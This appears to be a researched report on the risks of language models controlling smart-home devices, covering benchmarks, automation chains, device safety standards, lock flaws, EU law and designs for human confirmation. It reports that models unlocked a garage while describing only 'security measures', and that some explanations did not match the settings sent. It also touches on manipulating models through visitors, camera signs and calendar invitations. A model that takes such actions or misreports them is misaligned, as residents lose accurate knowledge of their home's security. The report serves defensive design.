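Small changes in the instructions can make a model much more likely to act. Hewitt originally instructed the models to change nothing if no device was relevant. When she removed that instruction, the models refused fewer valid commands in the largest home. But in the smallest home, which had only lights, most of the test commands were impossible, and the models often acted on them anyway. Gemma chose a suitable device, or correctly chose none, 98% of the time before the change and 21% after. More detailed instructions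 and a small change to the model's settings eventually brought Qwen to 84% correct in the largest home.

Hewitt's scoring did not penalise extra changes. If a model dimmed the right lamp and also unlocked the garage, the reply could still count as correct. The error rates may therefore be too low in the cases that matter most for a lock.

### Commands that defeat their purpose

Some of Hewitt's stranger requests led to such extra changes. When told to prepare for an "AI apocalypse", Cogito locked the front door, turned on the security camera and set the garage lock to "unlocked". It explained that locked doors were a good defence and that the unlocked garage was an escape route.

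Every device in that command existed and could accept the value it was given. Hewitt designed a rule-based gatekeeper to block invalid commands, but it would stop this one only if the owner had also forbidden unlocking the garage.

Qwen refused the apocalypse request as too vague, but it made a similar mistake with an ordinary command. It turned on the camera, locked the front door and set the garage lock to "unlocked", then replied, "Enabled security measures to guard the home." This reply is arguably worse than Cogito's, which at least mentioned the garage, because it gives a resident no reason to check the lock.

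Qwen also set the garage to "unlocked" when the command was to simulate a library on the moon. It listed settings for all 24 devices, but its explanation mentioned only the lighting and the closed windows, not the garage. The models set the garage to "unlocked" so often that they may have copied its starting state from the description of the home. If so, the garage was already unlocked, but the resident would still have gone to bed believing the house was secure.

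All three models that Hewitt tested on openly dangerous requests refused to flood the house or set it on fire. But the request to guard the home had a harmless purpose, and the risk came from one setting in the model's answer.

Hewitt rated 390 of Qwen's explanations herself and found that 12, or about 3%, did not match the settings in the command. At ten commands a day, that would be about two mismatches a week. The explanation comes from the same model as the command, not from the lock, so it can't confirm where the bolt is.

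### Several devices in one command

Someone going to bed may ask for the lights to go off, the heating to go down and the back door to lock in one sentence. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on requests like this in 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices. Some commands were valid, some involved devices or functions that the home didn't have, and some mixed the two.

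Li and colleagues' success rate counts a command only if every operation in it is right, while their F1 score gives partial credit. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, given four worked examples in its instructions, succeeded on 83.8% of valid commands for one device and correctly rejected 88.4% of impossible ones. On mixed commands, its F1 score was 85.6% but its success rate was only 38.5%.

The gap comes mostly from the length of the commands, which had about 6.2 operations on average. If a model gets each operation right with probability $q$, and its errors are independent, the chance of getting all $n$ right is $q^n$. Using the F1 score as a rough value for $q$ gives

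$$0.856^{6.2} \approx 0.38.$$

A system that seems reliable with single commands can therefore fail most of the time with long ones. A partly correct result may be good enough for a lamp, but if the lights go out and the heating goes down, the resident will probably assume the door has locked too.

Adding the worked examples raised GPT-4o's success rate from 2.1% to 23.4% on mixed commands, and from zero to 61.9% on the 97 commands in which every part was impossible. In one typical error, GPT-4o was told to turn up an air purifier in a storage room that had none, and it produced a setting anyway. In every category, a small Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained on their commands did better than GPT-4o with examples, but its success rate stayed below 70% for both valid and mixed commands involving several devices.

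Newer models do not seem to have solved the problem. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), an Oregon State University study, tested six models on 250 of the mixed commands. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 86.2%, about the same as o3-mini. Grok 4.1 did best, with 89.9% after software had used training examples to improve its instructions. The study gives no success rates, but a model that got each operation right 90% of the time would get all of a six-part command right only about half the time.

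Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also ran the models in a loop, where each model acts, receives the result and decides what to do next. This lowered the F1 score for five of the six models, so more chances to act do not necessarily help a model correct its mistakes.

### When one action sets off another

A model can also cause a lock to open without sending it a command, because one automation can start another. Chi, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes*, describe each rule by its trigger $T$, its condition $C$ and its action $A$. One rule sets off another when

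$$A_1 \mapsto T_2 \quad \text{and} \quad C_1 \cap C_2 \neq \emptyset,$$

which means that the action of rule 1 supplies the trigger of rule 2, and that the conditions of both can hold at the same time.

In one example, one rule turns on the television when a resident sends a voice message, and another opens the window when the television comes on if the room is above 30°C. A resident who sends the message on the way home, to catch a programme on arrival, may therefore open the window while the house is empty. Each rule makes sense on its own, and testing them together on a cool day would not reveal the problem.

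Many hubs also have modes such as "home", "away" and "sleep", and a single mode change can trigger a series of rules. *SAFECHAIN* (2019) describes a real home with about 70 rules. One rule switched the house to "home" mode when a family member arrived, and another disarmed the security cameras whenever that mode began. A siren for open doors worked only in the other modes. The study was about attackers who fake an arrival, but a model that switched the house to "home" mode by mistake would also disarm the cameras.

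The rules in that house disarmed cameras, but an owner could easily add one that unlocks the back door in "home" mode. Suppose a resident says from the car, "We're nearly home." The model switches the mode to "home", and the door unlocks twenty minutes before anyone arrives. Another rule that heats the house when it is cold and the mode is "home" would start the heater too. The model has made one harmless-looking tool call, and leaving "unlock" off its list of permitted functions would not have kept the door locked.

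Such chains are hard to find by reading the rules. With 70 rules, there are $70 \times 69 = 4{,}830$ ordered pairs in which one rule might set off another, not counting longer chains. Chi and colleagues wrote a program to search for these chains. They also tested two rules that gave opposite commands to the same window opener. Its switch sometimes turned on, sometimes turned off, and sometimes did both in either order, so nobody could predict whether the window would end up open.

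Some evidence suggests that homes break household rules more often when a model controls the settings. In *From Ideal to Real*, Li, Ban and colleagues (2026) had language models stand in for residents and choose the settings in a simulated room every half hour, using six years of weather records. The simulated home sometimes broke four of its ten policies even without the models, and violations became more common with them. One of the policies the models broke most often was keeping the window closed in "away" mode.

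The study treats this as a sign of realistic human unpredictability, but it could equally be the result of poor models. All three were old, and their instructions used 0 for an open window and 1 for a closed one, although 0 meant "off" for everything else.

### When the model is slow or offline

A cloud model works only while the home's internet connection and the provider's service are both running. RinGPT 2.0, for example, needs speech recognition and three model requests in a row. If each of those four steps finishes on time in 99% of cases, and delays are independent, all four finish on time in about 96%. The doorbell would then fail to answer properly for roughly one visitor in 25.

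Models do not yet handle such failures well themselves. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested this with 25 cases that included power cuts, cloud outages, broken network connections and sensors that disagreed. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the cases, and the researchers checked them. F1 scores ranged from 33% to 49%, with margins of error of about five to ten points.

The results hardly support the researchers' conclusion that working in a loop helps with this kind of task. The margins overlap, and the more elaborate of the two loops beat the plain model in only three of six comparisons. A cloud model also can't repair an outage that has cut it off from the house.

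A model that runs at home doesn't depend on the internet. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez recommend this setup, although their own computer ran out of memory when they tried it. Hewitt's smaller models ran locally, and Qwen2.5 14B answered in about half a second. A newer version, Qwen3 14B, took four seconds on average and was no more accurate. Models that interpret video need more powerful equipment. The 30-billion-parameter vision model that Zhang and colleagues used needs about 60 gigabytes of graphics memory and took 4.9 to 8.6 seconds to answer, depending on the number of frames.

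A late command can be worse than none. If the software sets no time limit, the command to open may arrive after the expected guest has left and someone else is at the door. If the software stops waiting for a reply and sends the request again, both commands may get through. Unlocking a door twice does no extra harm, but many garage openers use the same signal for opening and closing, so the second command can undo the first.

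The effect of an outage also depends on the device's state when the outage begins. A locked door stays locked, and the visitor has to wait or use a key. A heater already running stays on if switching it off depends on the model.

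## What the devices can do, and the protection built into them

The harm from a wrong command depends on the device as well as the model, and some devices have built-in protection that works whatever command they receive. For example, a heater that keeps running through an outage is much less dangerous if it has its own thermostat and a switch that cuts the power when it overheats.

### Ranking devices by harm

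An owner can compare devices by how bad the worst outcome is, how soon it comes, whether anyone can undo it and whether anyone is there to notice. The last three matter in combination, because a wrong command does no lasting harm if somebody notices and reverses it soon enough.

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reverse}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

If a model turns off the boiler on a January morning after everyone has left for work, the pipes will probably take many hours to freeze, and the residents will notice the cold when they come home. If the model unlocks the front door instead, a burglar could be inside within a minute, and locking the door again after that would not help. The bolt moves so quietly that even someone upstairs may not hear it.

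The table starts with the devices that need the most protection. The order is a judgement, and a household with small children might put the garage door first.

| Device and riskier command | Worst likely harm | How soon | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | Danger in the opposite command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven or hob: on | Fire | Minutes | No | Not in an empty house | Very little |
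| Portable heater: on | Fire, if something covers it | Minutes to hours | No | Not in an empty house | A frail resident gets cold |
| Front door: unlock | Theft or violence | Seconds to hours | The unlocking, but not a break-in | Often not | Someone is shut out, or trapped in a fire |
| Garage door: close | Crushing injury | Seconds | No | Only someone nearby | An open garage admits an intruder |
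| Burglar alarm: disarm | A break-in without a warning | Hours | Yes, until the break-in | Rarely | False alarms |
| Water valve: open | Flood, if a pipe or hose has failed | Minutes to hours | The valve, but not the damage | Not in an empty house | No water, even for sprinklers on the same pipe |
| Window: open | Intruder or rain | Minutes to hours | Mostly | Perhaps, from the draught | Trapped fingers, or smoke that can't escape |
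| Boiler: off in winter | Cold rooms, frozen pipes | Hours to days | Yes, at first | Yes, if at home | Wasted fuel |
| Lights: on | Wasted electricity | Hours | Yes | Usually | A stumble in the dark |

The harm a device can do is a better guide to choosing safeguards than the risk ratings in the study of calendar invitations, which rated the lights as high a risk as the boiler. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that AI controls, calls physical actions "typically irreversible". That description fits the devices at the top of the table well, but it is too strong for lamps and blinds.

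### Locking and unlocking are different risks

Letting a model lock a door is usually much safer than letting it unlock one. Google already makes this distinction in its list of automation actions. An owner should therefore grant permission for each command, not for each device.

Locking a door can also be dangerous. A resident might step outside to fetch a parcel, leaving her phone on the table, a pan heating on the hob and a toddler playing in the kitchen. If the door locks behind her, she needs a spare key, or a neighbour who has one, to get back in.

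One partner can also use the system to control the other. Whoever administers the hub can delete the other person's door code, lock the door from another city, turn down the heating and read a log of every arrival. A language model makes this easier for someone with no technical skill, who can type "don't let her in after ten" instead of writing an automation. The command comes from an authorised user, so authentication and defences against planted instructions don't stop it. A mechanical key and a thermostat with a working dial help the other person get in and adjust the heating without the administrator's consent, but they don't stop the administrator from reading the log.

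### When the power fails

Engineers classify electric locks by what they do when the power goes off. A *fail-safe* lock unlocks, which protects the people inside rather than their belongings, and a *fail-secure* lock stays locked.

A magnetic lock is fail-safe because an electromagnet holds the door and releases it as soon as the current stops. A burglar who can reach the fuse box may therefore be able to open the door. An electric strike, the part of the door frame that holds the latch, can be either fail-safe or fail-secure. A fail-secure strike needs current to release the latch, so a power cut keeps visitors out. Most battery-powered smart locks are neither, because a motor moves the bolt, which stays where it was when the battery died.

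A fail-secure lock doesn't have to trap anyone inside, because the inside handle can pull back the latch mechanically while the outside stays locked. Front doors usually work this way, so people can leave without relying on the power supply, the hub or the model.

The International Residential Code, a model code for houses that most US states use in some form, requires the exit door to open from the inside without a key, special knowledge or effort. A deadbolt that needs a key on both sides breaks this rule. So does a door that opens from the inside only after a PIN, a face scan or a spoken request, since a guest may not know the PIN and a camera can't recognise a face through smoke. A motor that turns the existing bolt usually leaves a knob that a resident can turn by hand. An owner should try the knob with the batteries out before relying on such a lock.

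The exit rule doesn't help people outside get in. Firefighters will break the door, but a caregiver arriving after a fall needs another way in, such as a mechanical key in a locked box.

### Garage doors that reverse

A garage door can crush a child, so US law requires its motor unit, or opener, to have built-in protection. The requirements come from UL 325, a standard from the safety organisation UL, and apply to openers made since January 1, 1993. Under the *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2024), the federal rule must include each revision that UL reports unless the US Consumer Product Safety Commission objects within 30 days. The 2024 changes were small and mostly concerned sensor tests.

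The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *16 CFR Part 1211* requires a garage door opener to begin reversing within two seconds when the descending door hits something, and to return the door to the top. Testers run 50 cycles with a solid object in the door's path. When the object lies on the floor, it is only one inch high. An opener that doesn't track the door's position must also raise the door if it hasn't fully closed within 30 seconds.

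Most openers have a second form of protection, usually a beam of light across the doorway. A pressure strip along the bottom edge of the door can serve instead, but it must respond to a force of 15 pounds or less. The opener must check whichever sensor it has each time the door closes. If that sensor is missing or a wire has broken, a closing door must rise again and an open door may not descend by more than a foot. The rule also allows a fallback in which the door closes only while a person within sight of it holds down a button.

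A garage door opener must still reverse the door on contact if there is a short circuit or a break anywhere in the low-voltage wiring outside the opener, so a hobbyist's badly connected board shouldn't disable this protection. If a model keeps sending the "close" command while a bicycle is in the doorway, the door should go back up each time.

Stricter rules apply when a garage door closes with nobody watching. UL 325 has allowed unattended closing since a 2009 revision, according to DASMA, a US trade association for door makers. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Automatic Residential Garage Door Operators* (2018) added requirements for separately sold accessories that close the door remotely.

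- A sound and a flashing light must warn people for at least five seconds before the door moves.
- Anyone who presses the wall button, a remote or a keypad during the warning cancels the closing.
- If the sensors reverse the door, the accessory may try once more. After two attempts it must stop until somebody uses one of the ordinary controls.
- The accessory may not close one-piece or swinging doors unattended.

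The limit of two attempts is particularly useful with a model that keeps retrying a failed action. However, DASMA (2020) warns that not all third-party devices and apps are certified for unattended closing, so buyers have to check with the manufacturer.

All of these protections are meant to prevent injuries from the door, and they do almost nothing to keep intruders out. The five-second warning is required only before the door closes, or before any movement if the accessory can't determine which way the door will go next. An owner who lets a model open the garage therefore needs other safeguards against burglary, especially if the garage has a door into the house.

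### Heat, time and remote control

Electric heaters usually contain a thermal cut-out, which breaks the circuit when it gets too hot. One common type uses a disc of two metals that expand by different amounts, so heat bends the disc and opens a switch. Another is a fuse that melts, after which somebody has to repair the heater. Many portable heaters also have a switch that cuts the power if they fall over.

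No command can override a cut-out wired directly into the power circuit. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards of this kind for robots, because checking a command's wording can't establish whether the resulting action is physically safe. For example, "Turn on the bedroom heater" sounds harmless, but doing so may start a fire if a blanket has slipped over the heater.

A cut-out measures the temperature at one point inside the heater, so it may not respond to a curtain scorching in front of the heater. Some types also reset themselves, so the heater cools, restarts and overheats again for as long as the command remains "on". The bimetal disc and the melting fuse can both prevent the heater's own parts from catching fire, but only the fuse stops the heating permanently.

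A time limit protects against a different failure, in which the command to switch off never arrives. If a model turns on a heater at nine in the morning and then loses its connection, a one-hour timer built into the heater turns it off at ten. Without the timer, the heater may run until someone comes home at six.

The general safety standard for household appliances, IEC 60335-1, also restricts remote operation. If remote use poses a hazard, a person must first set the appliance to remote mode by hand, and the appliance must show that it is in that mode. The person must also set the running time in advance, unless the appliance stops by itself at the end of a cycle or can safely run continuously. For an oven, this means that someone has recently stood in front of it and could have noticed anything left inside, such as a plastic tray.

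A smart plug bypasses this requirement. The owner leaves the heater's own switch on and lets the plug supply the power, so nobody has to set a remote mode or look at the heater before it starts. The instructions for many portable heaters warn against switching them on automatically this way, with a timer or remote control, because something may be covering the heater when it starts. The plug generally can't detect whether it is powering a lamp or a heater.

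### What a bare relay bypasses

The relay in Bandini's doorbell works much like a button in the hall that opens the door. A smart lock with a keypad or an app normally checks a code or a digital key, limits wrong attempts and records who opened the door. A relay connected to the door release bypasses these protections, so a wrong decision by the model is enough to open the door.

The same relay bypasses less of the built-in protection on a garage door. Under the federal rule, an accessory that sends only a momentary signal to start the door does not count as interfering with the obstruction protection, so the door still reverses if something blocks it. But a bare relay doesn't provide the additional five-second warning or limit of two attempts.

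A relay that stays closed is worse, because the door could come down with a faulty sensor and nobody watching. The fallback for a broken sensor relies on a person holding a button and watching the door, but a relay wired across that button produces the same electrical signal as a person pressing it. The door should still reverse on contact, but the light beam that ought to stop it before it touches anyone would not be working.

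A relay can also stay closed by accident if the program crashes after closing it. A fail-secure strike then stays unlocked until somebody notices, and the next visitor can walk in. A separate timer that cuts off each signal after a few seconds prevents this without relying on the program.

The relay should also be indoors. A talking doorbell has to be within the visitor's reach, and if the relay is in the same box, so are the wires that open the door. An intruder could unscrew the box and touch the wires together, which is easier than deceiving ChatGPT with a made-up story. An indoor relay protects the door only if it rejects commands from anyone who tampers with the outdoor unit.

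### Flaws in the lock itself

Replacing the relay with a good smart lock restores the missing checks, but the lock's software can have faults too. *A smart lock opens the front door the instant a paired phone* (Rojas, 2026) describes eleven flaws in locks and accessories from the Austrian maker Nuki. The article appeared in November 2026, but the flaws are from 2022. The security company NCC Group reported them to Nuki on April 20 of that year, and Nuki released patches on June 9.

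The original research, by Romero, Lorenzo and Del Valle Gil (2022) in *Technical Advisory*, also describes the lock's flaw differently from Rojas. The attacker needed the credentials of a keypad that the owner had already paired with the lock, whereas Rojas writes that the lock accepted commands from devices that "had never proven they were authorized". Romero and colleagues read the credentials from the keypad through test points on its circuit board. The lock should have let the keypad open the door only with a valid code, but it also accepted the ordinary unlock command from the keypad's account without a code. The researchers wrote a short program that used this to open the lock.

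This attack takes skill and a few undisturbed minutes with the keypad, but a keypad usually hangs outside, so the attacker doesn't have to get into the house first. The same mistake would be serious in a lock that a model controls. Limiting the rights of the doorbell's account protects the door only if the lock enforces those limits.

The lock and its bridge, the box that connects it to the home network, also didn't check that they were communicating with Nuki's real servers. Both copied incoming data into a fixed-size space in memory without checking its length. Romero and colleagues conclude that an attacker between the lock and the router could combine these two flaws to take over the device. They demonstrated the memory flaw in an emulator, so the evidence for a complete takeover is weaker than the evidence for the keypad attack.

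Three of the eleven flaws affected only the bridge's local web interface. Using one of them, the researchers took under four minutes to recover the password-like token that protects the interface. A keypad-only lock has no such interface. A model needs some connection to a lock to control it, and that connection adds ways to attack the lock even if the model never makes a mistake.

Nuki lists the firmware versions that fix the flaws, such as 3.3.5 for the Smart Lock 3.0 and 2.12.4 for the Smart Lock 2.0. Owners with those versions or later don't need to worry about the 2022 findings.

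Researchers keep finding flaws in other products. *Say Friend and Enter* (Aronsky, Strovinsky and Telem, 2024) reported vulnerabilities in locks with Sciener firmware that work with the TTLock app, including one that let someone reuse a virtual key. In 2026, Zhenghan Wang and Yang Liu presented further attacks on TTLock locks at the DEF CON security conference. These involved default keys built into the product and changes to the lock's clock, according to *Hacking TTLock smart locks using Bluetooth and time* (Laskov, 2026). Many locks use their clock to decide whether a temporary code has expired, so changing it could let a plumber keep using a code meant for one afternoon.

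A flaw can also lie in the standard that connects the devices. *Infect a smart home network to control and spy on everything* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a study by Nicolas Nino, Timothy Minning and Le Guan that found seven vulnerabilities in Matter, a common standard for smart homes. An attacker with brief physical access can take the credentials from one device and substitute another that uses its identity, then keep watching and controlling the home after leaving. Guests, tradesmen and partners who are moving out may have this access, though few burglars do.

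### What EU law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, makes cybersecurity a legal requirement for connected products. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting. According to Nuki's *Ahead of the CRA* (2026), they must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market. From December 11, 2027, products newly placed on the market must meet all the regulation's requirements.

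The Act lists smart door locks among its "important products", along with security cameras and alarm systems. Manufacturers can certify their own locks only if they follow recognised European standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise, they need an outside assessment. The locks must reach buyers with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and manufacturers must provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

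These duties would probably have caught the missing server check in Nuki's lock before it went on sale. The 24-hour deadline would have applied to the flaws NCC Group reported only if somebody was already exploiting them. The Act does not limit how often a lock may open for a photograph or a stranger's face, so buyers will still have to look for those figures. Nuki welcomes the law and wants strict enforcement, partly because rivals who ignore it would have lower costs.

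The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs compensation for harm. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A lock can be defective because its maker failed to supply a security update needed to keep the lock safe. An online service can also count as part of a product, and the directive's preamble mentions voice assistants that control other devices.

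If a burglar exploits a defect in a lock, the burglar's role doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Compensation covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. But the directive refers to damage or destruction of property and doesn't mention theft, so a household may be able to claim for a broken cabinet but not for the jewellery stolen from it.

Neither law gives much protection to someone who builds Bandini's doorbell at home. Nobody has sold the finished doorbell, and the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The companies that sell the board, the relay and the lock are responsible for defects in those products, but a relay that closes on a signal from the owner's program is working correctly.

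## Asking a person before acting

A relay can work perfectly and still let in the wrong person, so many systems ask someone before opening a door. This is usually called *confirmation*, a person's explicit approval of one particular action before the system carries it out.

Bandini's doorbell sends the owner a Telegram message only when ChatGPT decides not to open the door. The owner therefore reviews refusals but not decisions to open, which can let in an intruder. Asking the owner before every opening would fix this but add one message per guest.

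### Who can approve, and what they know

A confirmation is only as good as the person who gives it and the information they have.

| Form | Who can give it | What they can check | Could an impostor at the door supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken "yes" | Anyone the microphone can hear | Only the spoken question | Yes |
| Spoken PIN | Anyone who knows the digits | Only the spoken question | Yes, after overhearing or guessing the PIN |
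| Button in a phone notification | Anyone holding the phone | Whatever the notification shows | Only with the phone |
| The same, after a fingerprint or face check | Usually the phone's owner | Whatever the notification shows | Only with the phone and a way past the check |
| Button inside the front door | Anyone indoors | The visitor, through a window or peephole | No, unless someone inside helps |

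Asking for a spoken "yes" helps catch mishearing. If a resident says "lock the door" and the assistant asks whether to unlock it, the resident can say no. But a "yes" doesn't establish who said it. On a talking doorbell, the visitor is closest to the microphone and can give the answer. The "yes" may also be a reply to something else, much as an ordinary "thank you" triggered the calendar attack on Gemini.

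If a smart lock requires a PIN, a person must know a secret code to unlock the door by voice. Lock maker Tedee's *Why does a smart lock need a PIN in Google Home?* gives the example of a caller who leaves the message "Hey Google, unlock the door" on an answering machine within earshot of a smart speaker. Without a PIN, that message could unlock the door.

The PIN shows only that the speaker knows it. Wyze tells owners that anyone who says the right digits to a Google Home device can unlock a Wyze lock. Guessing is a minor risk if the system limits attempts, since three guesses at a random four-digit PIN have a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. Overhearing is a bigger risk, because a cleaner, neighbours or a visitor at the door may hear a resident say the PIN in the hall. Anyone who hears it can use it until someone changes it, without needing to clone a resident's voice.

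A phone notification is better in most homes because it reaches a particular person and can show them the visitor. Requiring a fingerprint or face check also stops a child or guest from approving a request on someone else's phone. Which? tests found that some phones' face checks accept a photograph of the owner, but an intruder outside would first need the phone.

With any of these methods, a visitor can still deceive the person who approves. Someone in a gas company jacket may persuade a resident as easily as they would persuade an AI model. But the resident can ask for a name and call the company before opening the door.

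### What Google and Amazon ask of a voice

The large platforms treated unlocking as a special case from early on. In 2016, Alexa could lock an August smart lock but not unlock it, while Apple's Siri could unlock it from an iPhone or Apple Watch. Fortune (2016) reports that August's chief executive, Jason Johnson, considered Siri more secure because, unlike Alexa, it was tied to an individual. A phone or watch normally has one owner and its own screen lock, whereas anyone in the room can talk to a smart speaker.

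When Amazon added voice unlocking to Alexa in 2018, it protected the feature with a PIN and left it off by default. To turn it on, Consumer Reports explained, the owner had to re-enter their Amazon password and set a PIN, which they then had to speak with every request. iClarified's *Schlage Smart Locks Gain Amazon Alexa Unlocking* (2018) adds that three wrong codes disabled the feature. This limit stops guessing, but a prankster whose voice reached the device could also use it to turn off voice unlocking for a resident who depends on it.

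The lock maker eufy's *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20 with Alexa or Google Voice* describes the same arrangement, with a four-digit PIN. Solity's *CONNECTING TO ALEXA With Android Device* lists separate switches for unlocking in the Alexa app and unlocking by voice. An owner can therefore leave app unlocking on and voice unlocking off, which is sensible for anyone whose speaker is near the front door.

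Google's *Secondary User Verification* sets PIN requirements that products must meet to be certified to work with its assistant. It requires a PIN for unlocking a lock, opening or closing a door, garage, gate or window, disarming an alarm, and switching a camera on or off. It allows a yes-or-no question for other actions but advises against using one for security devices. It requires a yes-or-no question only for the temperature of air conditioners in Japan. It does not require a PIN for heaters or ovens.

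When someone asks Google Assistant to unlock a door, it sends the command to the lock maker's service, which returns an error indicating that a PIN is needed. Assistant then asks the person for the PIN and sends the command again with the digits attached. The service compares those digits with the stored ones, so a persuasive sentence can't replace the PIN. A maker can also vary the rule, for example by requiring the PIN only when the resident's key fob is not near the door.

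Whether Google Home requires a PIN depends on the type of device and the function the maker registers. If a hobbyist connects the relay from Bandini's doorbell as a "switch", no PIN is required, because that category also covers fans and Christmas lights. The hobbyist could register the relay as a door or lock without new hardware, but would have to think of doing so.

Google's move from its older Assistant to Gemini has made voice unlocking stricter, at least for now. Google says the Gemini phone app can't complete security actions that need a PIN and opens or links to the Google Home app instead. Nuki says its customers currently can't lock or unlock their doors by voice through Google Home, and blames the switch to Gemini and the PIN requirement. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, a household that has moved its speakers to Gemini can't move them back.

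Sending the user to the app is good for security because a phone has its own lock and the app shows which door it controls, but it works poorly for people who chose voice control because their hands are full or don't work well. This can lead people to avoid the safeguard. In the forum thread *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, a Google specialist suggests switching a Pixel Watch back to the older assistant, and one user reports doing so on both their watch and phone.

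### Apps and automations

Apps usually require less confirmation than voice assistants do. In the Google Home app, some locks open with a tap and others require a passcode. Owners who find the passcode tedious can turn on one-tap unlock, which Google says stores the passcode on the phone. Only the phone's screen lock then protects the door, so anyone who picks up the phone while it is unlocked can open it.

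An automation may run when nobody is there to answer a question, so Google prohibits the riskiest actions. *Blocked actions in automations on Android* lists commands that software built on Google's automation tools can't include. They cover unlocking, opening or closing a door and switching on a boiler, fireplace or cooktop. The rule doesn't stop an automation from turning on a heater through a smart plug.

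Owners regularly run into this limit. RandyJG, in *August Door lock automations*, could create an automation to lock his door but not to unlock it, even though he had ticked an option to skip the security code. A Google specialist replied that the restriction is deliberate and prevents accidental or unauthorised unlocking. Google's script editor has the same restriction. TweetyWasHere, in *Script editor, unlock locks*, got an error for a line that set the lock to "false", meaning unlocked, but not after changing it to "true".

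Other services are less strict than Google about unlocking doors. IFTTT, a service that links products from different companies, offers a ready-made automation, *Unlock your Kwikset Smart Lock with a Google Assistant voice command*. When the user speaks a chosen phrase, Google Assistant activates a "scene" with that name, and IFTTT unlocks the door. Google's certification rules require a PIN for unlocking but not for activating a scene, so the phrase can be all someone needs to open the door. Schlage says that Alexa routines can also include unlocking. Owners who set one up should test whether Alexa still asks for the PIN before they rely on it.

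Home Assistant gives owners the most freedom. According to its documentation, the Google Assistant link treats locks, alarm panels and garage doors as secure devices, which voice commands can't open until the owner sets a PIN. But an automation inside Home Assistant can unlock a door without a PIN or a person's approval. The owner can add an optional approval step, in which the hub sends a notification with an "approve" button. On an iPhone, that button can require the phone's passcode.

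An intruder will use the easiest way to unlock the door. If a household requires a PIN for the voice command but also has a rule that unlocks the door when the camera detects a familiar face, an intruder who fools the camera doesn't need the PIN.

### What a good request contains

A notification that reads "Visitor at the door. Allow?" gives the resident almost nothing to judge by. A better one might read "Unlock FRONT DOOR for 10 seconds? Doorbell request, 14:02. Expires 14:03," with the camera picture and a button to play the visitor's recorded words below it.

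The request should name the exact action, because a summary can hide the dangerous part. Qwen's reply about enabling "security measures", for example, didn't mention the unlocked garage. A resident asked to approve "security measures" would have said yes, but would probably have questioned "Unlock GARAGE". Google's developer documentation includes both vague and specific sample questions. One is just "Are you sure?" after a remark about dimming a light, while another includes the device and the value, heating to 28 degrees.

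Fixed code should write the approval request from the command it is about to send. If the model writes the request, it can make the same mistake there as in the command, and a visitor who has influenced the model can also influence the wording. After the resident approves, the software should check that the command still matches the one in the request. Otherwise, the resident may approve a command for the front door, and a later model response may change it to the garage.

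The resident also needs the original picture, because a sign held up to the camera can distort the model's description. But the picture is small on a phone, an impostor may be wearing a real courier's uniform, and a blind resident can't use the picture at all. A recording of the visitor's voice, or a live call to the visitor, would help a blind resident more than a longer description from the same model.

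Fixed code should also decide when to ask the user, since some of the systems Zhang and colleagues tested never asked and one asked every time. A rule such as "always ask before unlocking" takes one line of code and works the same way on every run.

If a request to open the door expires after a minute, the visitor in the picture is probably still there when the resident approves it. Without a short expiry, a plumber could ring at two, get no answer and leave, and a resident who tapped "approve" at twenty past would open the door to whoever was there by then. A minute is long enough to look at a picture, and the visitor can ring again if the resident needs longer.

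Each approval should also work only once. The software can give every request a random number and accept an approval only if it carries that number, arrives before the deadline and has not already opened the door. Otherwise, a delayed or repeated message can open the door a second time. An "always allow" button also lets the door open again without a new approval, because it turns a decision about one visitor into a standing rule that the resident may forget.

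Finally, the software must treat no answer as a refusal. Letting a request go through after a delay would spare guests a wait in the rain, but it would also let in an intruder who rang while everyone was asleep. The rule is harder to apply when a resident has fallen and can't answer. In that case, the software should ask someone else instead of treating the silence as consent.

### Twenty requests a day

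Each extra question protects the home a little but makes the next one easier to ignore. If a system asks 20 times a day, the household has to answer 7,300 requests a year, which takes about 20 hours at ten seconds each. Asking only before consequential actions would reduce this to 52 requests and about nine minutes a year, if such actions come up about once a week.

The attention a person gives each request matters more than the time spent answering. If one request a year is a mistake or an attack, it is hidden among 7,299 harmless ones in the first household and 51 in the second. The second household's figure of one request a week assumes that couriers leave parcels outside. If each of five daily callers set off an unlock request, the household would get 1,825 a year.

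Research on computer security warnings supports the concern. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues scanned the brains of people viewing warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling with later ones. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. The study measured brain activity, so it doesn't show how many people would have approved something dangerous.

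Outside the laboratory, how often people heed a warning depends heavily on the warning itself. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings shown to real users. Chrome users continued past 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate, while Firefox users continued past 33%. In both browsers, users continued past fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings. The certificate warnings were often false alarms. Chrome also repeated them more often, because Firefox remembered a user's exceptions by default, though the warning designs also differed in other ways.

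People who supervise AI agents show a similar pattern. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But someone who approves requests that often comes to expect to approve the next one before reading it.

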